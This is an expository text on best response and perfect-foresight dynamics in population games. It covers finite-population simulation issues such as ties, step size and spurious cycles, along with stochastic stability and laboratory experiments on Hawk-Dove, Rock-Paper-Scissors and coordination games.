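Forward-looking players must know how the population state will change, whereas the standard rule only requires them to know the current state. In Matsui and Matsuyama's perfect foresight dynamics, revising players know they must keep their choice until their next chance to revise. They correctly forecast how the state will change and choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff over that time.

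Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2003), in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, write the value of choosing strategy i at time t as

Vᵢ(t) = (1 + θ) ∫ e^(−(1+θ)(s−t)) Fᵢ(x(s)) ds,

where the integral runs from t into the indefinite future. The probability of still being committed after a time s − t is e^(−(s−t)), and the player discounts future payoffs at the rate θ. If firms reconsider their choice every two years on average and discount the future at 10% a year, then θ = 0.2.

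In diag(1, 2), D is the better choice if the weighted average of its future shares exceeds 1/3. Suppose everyone plays U now but expects all revising players to choose D from now on. The share still playing U after s units of time would be e^(−s), and its weighted average is (1 + θ)/(2 + θ). If θ is less than 1, this average is below 2/3, so the average for D exceeds 1/3 and D is the better choice even for the first player to revise. Later players have still more reason to choose D, so all revising players choose it, as expected.

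The reverse move, from D to U, is impossible. If everyone plays D and expects a move to U, the average future share of D is also (1 + θ)/(2 + θ). This is more than 1/2 for any positive θ, and therefore above 1/3, so the first player to revise prefers to stay with D.

The same calculation for other starting points gives the states from which correct expectations can lead to each outcome:

| Discount rate θ | Population can move to D from | Population can move to U from |
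|---|---|---|
| Very large (myopic players) | d ≥ 0.33 | d ≤ 0.33 |
| 3 | d ≥ 0.17 | d ≤ 0.42 |
| 1 | Any state | d ≤ 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Any state | d ≤ 0.61 |

Under the myopic rule, both outcomes are possible only at d = 1/3. With foresight, both are possible across a range of values that includes 1/3, so even someone who knows the current state exactly may be unable to predict where the population goes.

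Matsui and Matsuyama's general result for two-strategy coordination games is that, if θ is small enough, the population can escape to the risk-dominant equilibrium from the other pure equilibrium, but not the other way round. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the better reply when opponents are equally divided. In diag(1, 2) that strategy is D. Small samples also favour D, and they make the move to it inevitable once anyone plays it. Foresight only makes the move possible, because if everyone plays U and expects this to continue, that expectation is also correct.

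Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer extend the analysis to larger games in which higher actions become more attractive when others choose higher actions. They show that in one three-player game the population can move from either of two strict equilibria to the other when θ is small, so foresight does not always select one. They also consider players who optimise but may forecast wrongly. In these games, if the population can reach an equilibrium from any state and correct forecasts cannot lead it away, mistaken but rationalizable forecasts cannot lead it away either.

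Barreiro-Gomez and Park (2025), in *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games*, add foresight through mean field games, which are models of large populations whose members optimise over time. Players choose how quickly to switch between strategies so as to maximise their payoffs up to a fixed date, minus a cost that grows with the square of the switching rate. If vᵢ is the expected value of currently playing strategy i, the best switching rate from i to j is

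ρᵢⱼ = [vⱼ − vᵢ]₊/qᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ sets the cost of that switch. These values depend on future population states, which in turn depend on how players switch, so the two have to be solved together.

When qᵢⱼ = 1, this is the Smith dynamic with anticipated values in place of current payoffs. As the time horizon shrinks to zero, it becomes the ordinary Smith dynamic, not the best response dynamic.

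## Simulating a finite population

The best response dynamic describes a continuum of players, in which a single switch never changes the population state. In a population of 100, each switch shifts the state by one percentage point, and chance determines who revises next. Simulating such a population shows what happens at ties, where the dynamic does not determine the path. But if too many players revise at once, the simulation can produce cycles that the dynamic does not have.

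### The procedure

With N players and two strategies, one step of the simulation works as follows:

1. Draw one of the N players at random.
2. Calculate what U and D earn at the current share d.
3. If one strategy earns more, the player adopts it. If the two tie, apply a tie-breaking rule.
4. Update the number of D players and advance time by 1/N.

If each draw selects one of the N players at random and advances time by 1/N, each player revises once per unit of time on average, as in the continuous model. If each draw advanced time by 1 instead, a population of 1,000 would seem to adjust ten times more slowly than a population of 100.

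*Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions* (Roth and Sandholm, 2012) also covers two other ways to time revisions. In one, each player revises with probability 1/N in every interval of length 1/N, so several players may revise together. The other uses the independent random clocks of the continuous model, so the time between revisions in the whole population is exponentially distributed with mean 1/N. The paper's large-population results hold for all three timings.

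In the coordination game diag(1, 2), suppose 40 of 100 players start with D. D is the best reply, and every switch makes it more attractive, so everyone eventually plays D and only the timing is random. With random clocks, the share playing D after one unit of time averages 77.9%, as in the equation, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. With 10,000 players, the standard deviation falls to 0.37 points.

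A finite population reaches the pure state, while the continuum only approaches it. The last of the 60 U players revises after 4.7 units of time on average. With 10,000 players, of whom 6,000 start with U, the average is 9.3 units.

### How closely the equation describes large populations

Roth and Sandholm prove that the simulated path is likely to stay close to some solution of the differential inclusion when N is large. For any time span and tolerance, the probability that the path strays further than the tolerance from every solution during that time goes to zero as N grows.

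The usual proof for smooth dynamics relies on a limit to how fast two solutions can separate. Best response dynamics have no such limit, because two solutions can leave the same tie between best replies in opposite directions. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large population follows some solution, but it doesn't determine which one.

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin had already studied processes whose steps shrink over time, such as fictitious play, in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (2005). They prove that such a process ends up in a set within which one can get from any state to any other by following solutions and making arbitrarily small jumps between them. It follows that fictitious play converges to Nash equilibria in potential games and two-player zero-sum games. Vyas and colleagues use the same method for players who each choose only once. Their process always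 settles at a single state when there are two strategies, but it may cycle when there are more than two.

In a population of fixed size N, the steps do not shrink, so random movement never dies out. Roth and Sandholm show that as N grows, the population still spends almost all its time near states to which some solution of the best response dynamic returns. In potential and contractive games, these states are the Nash equilibria. The result holds for every tie-breaking rule, but the Nash equilibria include unstable mixed ones, and some rules keep a population at one of them.

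### A tie with 99 players

Suppose that 33 of 99 players in diag(1, 2) play D. The state is exactly d = 1/3, where the two strategies tie. A continuum population can stay at this tie for any length of time before moving toward either pure state, but in a finite population the tie-breaking rule determines what happens.

If indifferent players keep their strategies, the mix of strategies never changes. One third of the revising players are D players who choose D again, which is the proportion the stationary solution requires.

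If indifferent players toss a fair coin, the next draw produces a switch from U to D with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and a switch from D to U with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A draw therefore produces a switch with probability 1/2, and the first switch takes two draws on average, or about 0.02 units of time. That switch determines which strategy takes over, because D is the only best reply when there are 34 D players and U is the only best reply when there are 32. D therefore takes over with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

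D has the advantage because twice as many U players as D players might switch. If indifferent players choose D with probability s, D wins with probability 2s/(1 + s), so the odds are even when s = 1/3.

| What players do at the tie | Average time to the first switch | Probability that D wins |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their strategies | Never | – |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.020 | 2/3 |
| Choose D with probability 1/3 | 0.023 | 1/2 |
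| Always choose D | 0.015 | 1 |
| Leave themselves out of the count | 0.010 | 2/3 |

In the last row, each player considers only the other 98 people. A U player sees 33 D players among them, slightly more than a third, and switches to D. A D player sees 32, slightly less than a third, and switches to U. Nobody is indifferent, so the first player drawn moves the population away from the mix. Roth and Sandholm point out that excluding oneself is appropriate if the game represents random matching, since players are not matched with themselves.

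With N = 100, ties cannot occur if players count themselves, because a third of 100 is not a whole number. The population always ends up all U if it starts with 33 D players, and all D if it starts with 34. If players count only the others, ties can occur at 33 D players, because each U player then sees 33 D players among 99 others, which is exactly a third. If tied players toss a coin, the population ends up all D from this state about 45% of the time.

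None of the rules in the table produces the solutions that wait at the mix and then leave. Roth and Sandholm conclude that these solutions describe large populations only if indifferent players' choices depend on the past, for instance if everyone keeps their strategy until a certain date. In a small population, reluctance to switch can also cause a delay. If indifferent players switch only once in 100 revisions, a population of 99 stays at the mix for about one unit of time on average. With 9,999 players, the average wait is 0.01 units.

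For similar reasons, a finite population cannot follow some of the continuum's paths in Zeeman's game. The continuum can move along a line of states at which U and D tie. A single switch in a finite population always moves the state parallel to one of the triangle's sides, and the line is not parallel to any side, so any switch takes the population off it. Roth and Sandholm construct a variant with payoff rows (0, 3, −2), (−9, 0, 10) and (−1, 2, 0), in which the corresponding line is parallel to a side. If players of the second strategy always break the tie in favour of the first, and no one else switches, the population moves along this line to the equilibrium at its end.

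In the anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1), tie-breaking has little effect. When 100 players break ties by coin toss, the number playing D stays between 49 and 51 once it reaches 50. If players leave themselves out of the count, they strictly prefer their own strategies at an equal split, so the population stops there. With 99 players an equal split is impossible, and if players count themselves, the number playing D keeps moving between 49 and 50.

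### When too many players revise at once

To save computing time, we might let a share h of the population revise together at each step, with everyone responding to the same state. In the anti-coordination game, all of them choose D when d is below 1/2 and U when it is above. The next state is therefore (1 − h)d + h in the first case and (1 − h)d in the second. From almost any starting point, the population ends up alternating between

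(1 − h)/(2 − h) and 1/(2 − h).

If a fraction h of the population revises at each step, D's share alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 for h = 0.5, between 47.4% and 52.6% for h = 0.1, and between 49.75% and 50.25% for h = 0.01. With h = 1, everyone switches strategy in each round. The two shares always average 1/2, so a graph of average play would not show the error.

Coordination games are less sensitive to a large step, because revising players never push the state back across the threshold. In diag(1, 2), it affects only the timing. Ten steps with h = 0.1 leave 34.9% of the original U players, whereas 36.8% should remain after one unit of time. Advancing time by −ln(1 − h) instead of h at each step removes the discrepancy.

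Errors are larger in Rock-Paper-Scissors. When wins equal losses, the equal split attracts the population in continuous time, but Bednarik and Hofbauer show that with steps of any fixed size it repels the population, which ends up circling in a band around it. If half the players revise at each step, for example, the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors can repeat the sequence

(4/7, 1/7, 2/7), (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

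These are also the corners of the Shapley triangle in the game where a loss subtracts twice as much payoff as a win adds. The dynamics do cycle in that game, so someone who saw only these three states could not tell the false cycle from the real one.

The number of cycles grows as the step size h falls. A cycle of three steps exists at every step size, and longer ones appear at smaller h, with lengths of 6, 9, 12 and so on. When about 5% of players revise at each step, seven cycles coexist, and the starting point determines which one the population joins. Hofbauer reports in *Game Dynamics* that the corresponding cycles in matching pennies have lengths that are multiples of four.

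The band shrinks slowly as the steps get smaller. We can measure it by Paper's share when Rock's share passes 1/3, since both shares would be 1/3 at equilibrium. If a fraction h = 1% of players revises at each step, Bednarik and Hofbauer's formula for the outer edge of the band gives 38.7%, an error of 5.3 percentage points. Making the steps a hundred times smaller reduces the error only to 0.6 points, because the width of the band is roughly proportional to the square root of h. The band shrinks in proportion to h if wins exceed losses, and approaches the Shapley triangle if losses exceed wins.

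Rerunning a simulation with much smaller steps is a good way to check whether a cycle is real, because a false cycle will contract towards the equilibrium instead of keeping its size.

### Coordinators mixed with anti-coordinators

Small populations can also fluctuate when only one player revises at a time. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) studies populations with two types of people. Coordinators choose strategy A when its share is at or above their personal threshold, and anti-coordinators choose A when its share is at or below theirs. With a new vaccine, for example, anti-coordinators want it only while few others are protected, and coordinators want it only once many have taken it safely.

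A finite population of coordinators always reaches an equilibrium. A population of anti-coordinators either reaches one or ends up moving between two states, like the 99 players above. A population with both types may fluctuate forever.

In one of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's examples, 12 of 30 people are anti-coordinators with a threshold of 0.885. Three are coordinators with a threshold of 0.89, and the other 15 are coordinators with much lower thresholds, who eventually all choose A. When 26 people play A, its share is 86.7%, so the anti-coordinators want A and the three high-threshold coordinators want B. When 27 play A, its share is 90%, so the anti-coordinators want B and the three coordinators want A.

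If the three coordinators revise first when 27 people play A, everyone may end up playing A. Anti-coordinators then switch away from A until only 26 people play it. If the three coordinators now revise before any anti-coordinator switches back, the number falls to 23. The number of A players can therefore keep moving between 23 and 30.

The two thresholds are so close together that no possible state of a 30-person population falls between them. With 240 people in the same proportions, the state with 213 A players (88.75%) falls between them. At that state both groups want B, so the number of A players cannot rise further. In the long run it moves only between 212 and 213.

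Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated populations that doubled in size from 30 to 3,840, with 100 runs for each size, and found that the range of fluctuation narrowed as the population grew. They prove that, in general, the fluctuations vanish with probability one as the population size N grows. This follows from Roth and Sandholm's theorem because the differential inclusion for such a population always converges to an equilibrium. The proof excludes some coincidences between thresholds and group sizes, but it does not depend on how people break ties.

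The minimum population size for a reliable simulation depends on the game. In another of their examples, with populations of 28 and 56, the share of players choosing A either settles at 11/28 or fluctuates around 6/7. The fluctuations disappear only in larger populations.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

So far, revising players have never chosen a worse strategy, so a population that reaches a pure equilibrium stays there. If players occasionally make mistakes, the population can leave it. Sandholm distinguishes between studying a finite population over a fixed time span as N grows, as in the approximation theorem, and studying it over an infinite time span as the noise disappears or the population grows, as in stochastic stability analysis.

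*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which players can make mistakes in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players reply to incomplete information about past play and sometimes err. Young finds that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time. In two-strategy coordination games, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in diag(1, 2) is the state where everyone plays D.

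The reason is that escaping from D takes more mistakes than escaping from U. If 100 players all play U, D becomes the best reply once 34 of them have switched by mistake, whereas if they all play D, it takes 67 mistakes for U to become the best reply. If each revision is a mistake with a small probability ε, the chance of escaping is of the order of ε³⁴ from U and ε⁶⁷ from D. As ε approaches zero, escapes from D become vanishingly rare compared with escapes from U.

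This argument assumes that mistakes are about equally rare in every state. If players instead err with probability ε² when U is the best reply and ε when D is, the probability of leaving U is of order ε⁶⁸, so the population spends almost all its time at U.

Even when the argument selects D, the population may take far too long to reach it. The table gives the average time before D first becomes the best reply, if everyone starts with U and 10% of revisions are mistakes.

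| Players | Mistakes needed to leave U | Mistakes needed to leave D | Average wait at U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 34 |
| 20 | 7 | 14 | 113 |
| 50 | 17 | 34 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 34 | 67 | 760 million |

If people revise once a day on average, 100 players wait about two million years. Mistakes keep about ten of them on D at any time, with a standard deviation of three, so to reach 34 the number must rise eight standard deviations above its mean. Rarer mistakes make the prediction sharper but delay it further. With ten players, reducing the mistake rate from 10% to 1% lengthens the wait from 34 units of time to about 130,000.

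Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, objected that in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines play over any realistic period. The approximation theorem likewise implies that a large population that starts near U stays near U over a fixed time span.

Ellison also found that mistakes may determine the outcome much sooner when people interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose 100 people stand in a circle and each plays diag(1, 2) with the person on either side. D is the best reply if at least one neighbour plays D. If everyone plays U and one person switches to D by mistake, both neighbours want to switch to D, while the person who erred wants to switch back. A neighbour revises first with probability 2/3. In that case, the two adjacent D players have no reason to switch back, and D spreads in both directions, reaching the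 whole circle after about 50 units of time without further mistakes. The number of mistakes needed does not depend on the size of the circle.

Not all networks have this effect. Montanari and Saberi show in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* that the better strategy spreads fast on poorly connected, low-dimensional networks such as the circle, but slowly on well-connected ones such as random networks. Small samples, discussed in the previous section, can also speed up selection, even without local structure.

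## Comparing the model with laboratory behaviour

An experiment can check four predictions of the best response dynamic. The model predicts which direction the population moves from each state and, if we know how often people revise their strategies, how long the move takes. It also predicts where the population ends up, which may be a pure state, a mixed state or a cycle. Finally, it implies that everyone who switches strategy switches to a best reply.

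With two strategies in one population, the replicator and Smith dynamics predict the same direction of change as best response dynamics, so observing that direction does little to favour best response dynamics over the other two. Most experiments report the share of all choices that are best replies, which is easy to misread because the model's prediction concerns only switches. Someone who already uses the best reply may not have reconsidered for a while, and near a mixed equilibrium nobody gains much by using the better strategy.

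### Hawk-Dove in one population and in two

Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions of their Hawk-Dove game, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. In half of the periods, each person played against all the others. In the other half, the software split the subjects into two equal groups, and each person played only against the other group. Subjects could switch strategy whenever they liked and earned money continuously. The computer chose everyone's initial strategy at random. The instructions explained both kinds of matching, but nobody told the subjects which one was in use.

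All periods started with about 50% Hawks. The table compares the predictions with estimates for the end of a period.

| | One population: predicted | Observed | Two populations: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two groups' shares of Hawks | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

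The single population reached the mixed equilibrium within a few seconds and stayed near it. The two populations separated into a mostly Hawk group and a mostly Dove group. After two minutes, on average, one player in the Hawk group and one or two in the Dove group still used the other strategy.

A single revision rate does not explain both results. In the model, one population takes 0.41 units of time to go from 50% Hawks to two thirds. If that took five seconds in the laboratory, one unit would be about 12 seconds. Two populations that started with 50% and 45% Hawks would then be 95 percentage points apart after about 40 seconds, but the subjects were only 60 percentage points apart after 120 seconds.

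Noisy choices could explain the incomplete separation. The estimates in the table correspond to about 88% Hawks in one group and 28% in the other. The logit rule has a rest point near these values, at 86% and 29%, if the noise level is about 1.9 in the game's payoff units. But the same noise would keep a single population at 59% Hawks, well below the observed 69%. The two groups were also still separating when the periods ended, so the close fit may be a coincidence.

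In the one-population periods, only about 60% of subjects were using the better strategy at any moment. If 12 people each played Hawk with probability 2/3 regardless of what the others did, the figure would be 51%. If they strictly followed best replies one at a time, they would stop at eight Hawks, with everyone using a best reply. Each Hawk would then face seven Hawks among 11 opponents and prefer Hawk, while each Dove would face eight and prefer Dove. The real groups kept moving, probably because mistakes reduced earnings so little. At eight Hawks, switching lowers a Hawk's earnings by 0.27 and a Dove's by 0.55, from about 5. In the two-population periods, the incentives were larger and about 80% of subjects used the better strategy.

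The random starting strategies also tested whether only the current state matters. In 20 periods, the group that had ended the previous period with more Hawks started below two thirds Hawks, and the other group started above. Under the best response dynamic, the groups should have kept these new roles, but in nine of the 20 periods they returned to their old ones. In another 11 periods, both groups started on the same side of two thirds and the start favoured a reversal only slightly. The groups returned to their old roles in ten of these. Either subjects remembered earlier periods or one group contained more aggressive people, and the model allows for neither.

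Continuous play may have been important for the separation. In a 1996 experiment by Daniel Friedman, subjects chose simultaneously in each of 10 to 16 rounds. Play in two-population Hawk-Dove came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases.

### Coupled populations

Volker Benndorf and co-authors studied Hawk-Dove games in which people meet members of both their own population and another one. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, summarises two of their papers. The first, from 2016, tests in continuous time how the importance of encounters within each population affects whether the populations mix or separate. It includes an intermediate range where theory predicts that one population uses a single strategy and the other mixes. The second, from 2017, finds fewer Hawks than predicted at the symmetric mix and less separation than predicted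 when the populations diverge. Both deviations fit the logit dynamic but not the replicator dynamic. They are also evidence against exact best replies, which lead to the same stable end points as the replicator dynamic in these games.

Stephenson's experiment has a population of attackers and a population of defenders, and each player chooses one of two targets. Attackers earn more at the target that fewer defenders guard, and defenders earn more at the target that more attackers choose. Players on both sides also earn more when more of their own population choose the same target as they do. The payoffs put weight M on the conflict between the populations and weight C on matching one's own side. When C = 0, the game is matching pennies. As long as C is smaller than M, the only equilibrium has each population split equally between the two targets.

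The experiment is a good test of the dynamics because the equilibrium stays the same while the predicted motion changes. Best replies lead to the equilibrium when C = 0 and to a cycle around it for any positive C. We can calculate that the corners of the cycle lie at a distance r/√(1 + r²) from the equilibrium, where r = C/M. This distance is 0.04 in the weak treatment and 0.68 in the strong one.

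Stephenson ran two sessions for each treatment, with ten attackers and ten defenders per session. The players played eight periods of 40 seconds and could choose any mix of the two targets with a slider. The table shows the average distance from equilibrium. For scale, one player moving fully from one target to the other shifts the state by 0.1.

| Treatment (dollars per minute) | Best response cycle | Fitted logit dynamic | Observed |
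|---|---|---|---|
| M = 5.00, C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| M = 4.80, C = 0.20 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.071 |
| M = 2.60, C = 2.40 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Play rotated around the equilibrium in the predicted direction in all three treatments and strayed much further from it in the strong treatment. Evolutionary stability does not predict this difference, since it classifies the weak and strong treatments as equally unstable. The logit dynamic is more accurate than exact best replies, but it still predicts nearly twice the observed distance from equilibrium.

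Subjects also often switched to the target that currently earned less, though less often when the loss was larger. Neither the best response dynamic nor the Smith dynamic allows such switches. The fitted noise level is $0.60 per minute, so a revising player would choose the better target 73% of the time if it paid $0.60 a minute more. Some of the switches to the worse target may have been deliberate. Someone who foresees the cycle will move just before the other target becomes better, and this will appear in the data as a move to a worse strategy.

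### Cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Early experiments on Rock-Paper-Scissors found little sign of cycles. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) added a fourth strategy, Dumb, which is never the only best reply. Groups of 12 played in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. When payoffs were high and theory predicted instability, average play was slightly closer to the TASP, the average over the Shapley triangle, than to the Nash equilibrium. But the choices were noisy, and no cycles were visible.

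Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) then moved to continuous time in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. They ran 11 sessions, each with eight subjects and 25 three-minute periods. The experiment used three games with the same equilibrium, in which the strategies have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. The equilibrium is stable in one game because wins outweigh losses, and unstable in the other two because losses outweigh wins. The Shapley triangles of the two unstable games run in opposite directions.

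In the continuous treatments, play cycled in the predicted direction in all three games, including the reversed one. The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as the model predicts, but their size did not match it:

- In the stable game, play should have reached the equilibrium. It kept circling at a distance of about 0.1.
- In the unstable games, the cycles stayed smaller than the Shapley triangle, whose typical distance from the equilibrium is about 0.43. The replicator dynamic, whose cycles would grow to the edges of the state space, does worse.

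Cason and colleagues find that noisy best replies, such as the logit rule, can produce cycles of about the observed size in the unstable games. But noise alone does not explain the cycles in the stable game, because the logit dynamic converges there at every noise level. The cycles may also arise because several people adjust at once, as in simulations with large steps. This fits the finding that cycles were generally larger in treatments where the population could move further in one step.

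Average play in the unstable games was usually closer to the TASP than to the Nash equilibrium. When subjects could adjust instantly in the first unstable game, they averaged 25% Rock, 32% Paper and 44% Scissors, compared with 24%, 31% and 45% at the TASP. When they could only adjust slowly in the same game, however, the averages were 23%, 28% and 49%, which is closer to the Nash equilibrium.

The experiment is weaker evidence about speed, because the lap time depends heavily on the software as well as on how often people reconsider. In the slow treatment, the software took ten seconds to move a player from one pure strategy to another, and the population completed about 10 to 12 laps in three minutes. With instant adjustment, the population could complete more than a dozen laps in one minute.

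Some treatments used 20 simultaneous rounds per period instead of continuous time. Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in these treatments of the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in their method of counting cycles and finds significant cycles in all the discrete-time treatments. If the correction is right, cycles are clearer in continuous time but do not require it.

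### Departures from best replies in coordination games

The share of best replies is much higher in coordination experiments. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, find that 96% of decisions were best replies to the previous round. Players deviated less often when deviating meant a larger loss in payoff. Deviations also varied from person to person, and they varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error.

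*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) appears to use data from the same experiment. Twenty people were arranged in a circle, each linked to four others, and chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. They earned 1 for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite colour, which was red for half of them and blue for the rest. The logit rule fits departures from the best reply well, with a noise level of about 0.67. At that level, a person departs from the best reply 18% of the time if doing so loses them 1, about 1% of the time if it loses them 3, and once in about 1,800 decisions if it loses them 5.

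Only 4% of decisions departed from the best reply, but the exact best response model still failed to predict how the groups behaved. In one version of the game, the bonus was 1 and each person had two neighbours of each type. If everyone starts with their favourite colour in this version, exact best replies keep them there forever, but all three groups quickly settled on one colour. Two people switching by mistake can be enough to cause this, because the change spreads around the circle as in Ellison's model. When the bonus was 3, the mistakes did not spread, and all three groups kept both colours. The logit model predicted both results.

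In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions, each with 20 subjects and 200 rounds. Within a session, everyone interacted with everyone else. One group preferred to coordinate on action a and the other on action b. About 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. Mistakes became rarer over time but were still common enough to move every session between the regions of different equilibria, from 5 to 27 times.

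These departures did not look like random mistakes. Subjects who departed from the best reply in one round did so again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for subjects who had just played the best reply. When a was the best reply, the group that preferred b departed in 18% to 35% of choices, depending on the game, and the group that preferred a departed in 1% to 7%. In exit surveys, some subjects said they had wanted to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

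Lim and Neary also find that departures from the best reply depended on its payoff but not on the alternative's, which contradicts the logit rule. This result is less secure than the others. Within one group, each additional person who chooses a raises the payoff of a and lowers that of b by fixed amounts, so the two payoffs always change together. The analysis can separate their effects only by comparing different groups and different best replies, and people's preferences for one of the actions also affect these comparisons.

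Mäs and Nax, by contrast, find little evidence that departures from the best reply cluster in time. Their subjects may have had less reason to protest, because each was placed on a circle, saw only four neighbours and did not know what anyone else wanted. Subjects in Lim and Neary's experiment saw the total number choosing each action and knew that others shared their preference, so they could hope that a protest would achieve something.

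Players' mistakes need not favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, although models with rare mistakes often select it. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports that experienced subjects coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoff even though it was risk-dominated. Their reactions when someone departed from an established equilibrium also gave little evidence that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

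Even if most choices in a coordination game are best replies, this is weak evidence that players follow the best-response rule exactly. Once a group has coordinated, the best reply is to repeat the last choice, so players who act from habit or copy the majority would behave the same way. *Learning in network games* (2018) therefore uses an anti-coordination game, where different learning rules more often predict different choices.

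### What subjects saw

The experiments differed in how directly they supplied the payoff information that the model takes for granted.

| Experiment | What subjects saw | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Oprea and colleagues | Payoff table, opponents' average choice now and earlier, own and opponents' current earnings | Which strategy earns more against that average |
| Stephenson | Current earnings from each target, but not other people's choices or earnings | Nothing |
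| Cason and colleagues | A colour map of the payoff to every possible mix, and a graph of average play | Nothing |
| Lim and Neary | Payoff tables, the number choosing each action in the last round, own payoff | The expected payoff of each action |
| Mäs and Helbing | Four neighbours' last choices, but not their payoffs or the shape of the network | Which colour pays more, given those choices |

Subjects in Stephenson's experiment could see directly which target paid more and still often moved to the other one, so a lack of information cannot explain those moves. Mäs and Helbing deliberately withheld the information that people would need to imitate successful neighbours or plan ahead. Their 96% figure therefore applies to situations where replying to the last round is the easiest sensible rule, and it may be lower where people can also see what others earn. Lim and Neary acknowledge that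 their ten-second time limit and sparse feedback may have pushed subjects towards best replies.

The experiments also did not reproduce the model's random alarm clocks. Subjects could revise at any moment or had to choose in every round, and they watched a screen that constantly reminded them of the game. Stephenson's fit gives a probability of 0.67 that a subject revises in a given time step, but those subjects had nothing else to attend to for 40 seconds, so we cannot infer from it how often commuters reconsider their route. None of these five experiments made subjects rely on a few randomly drawn members of a large population, so they do not test the predictions of the sampling best response dynamic.
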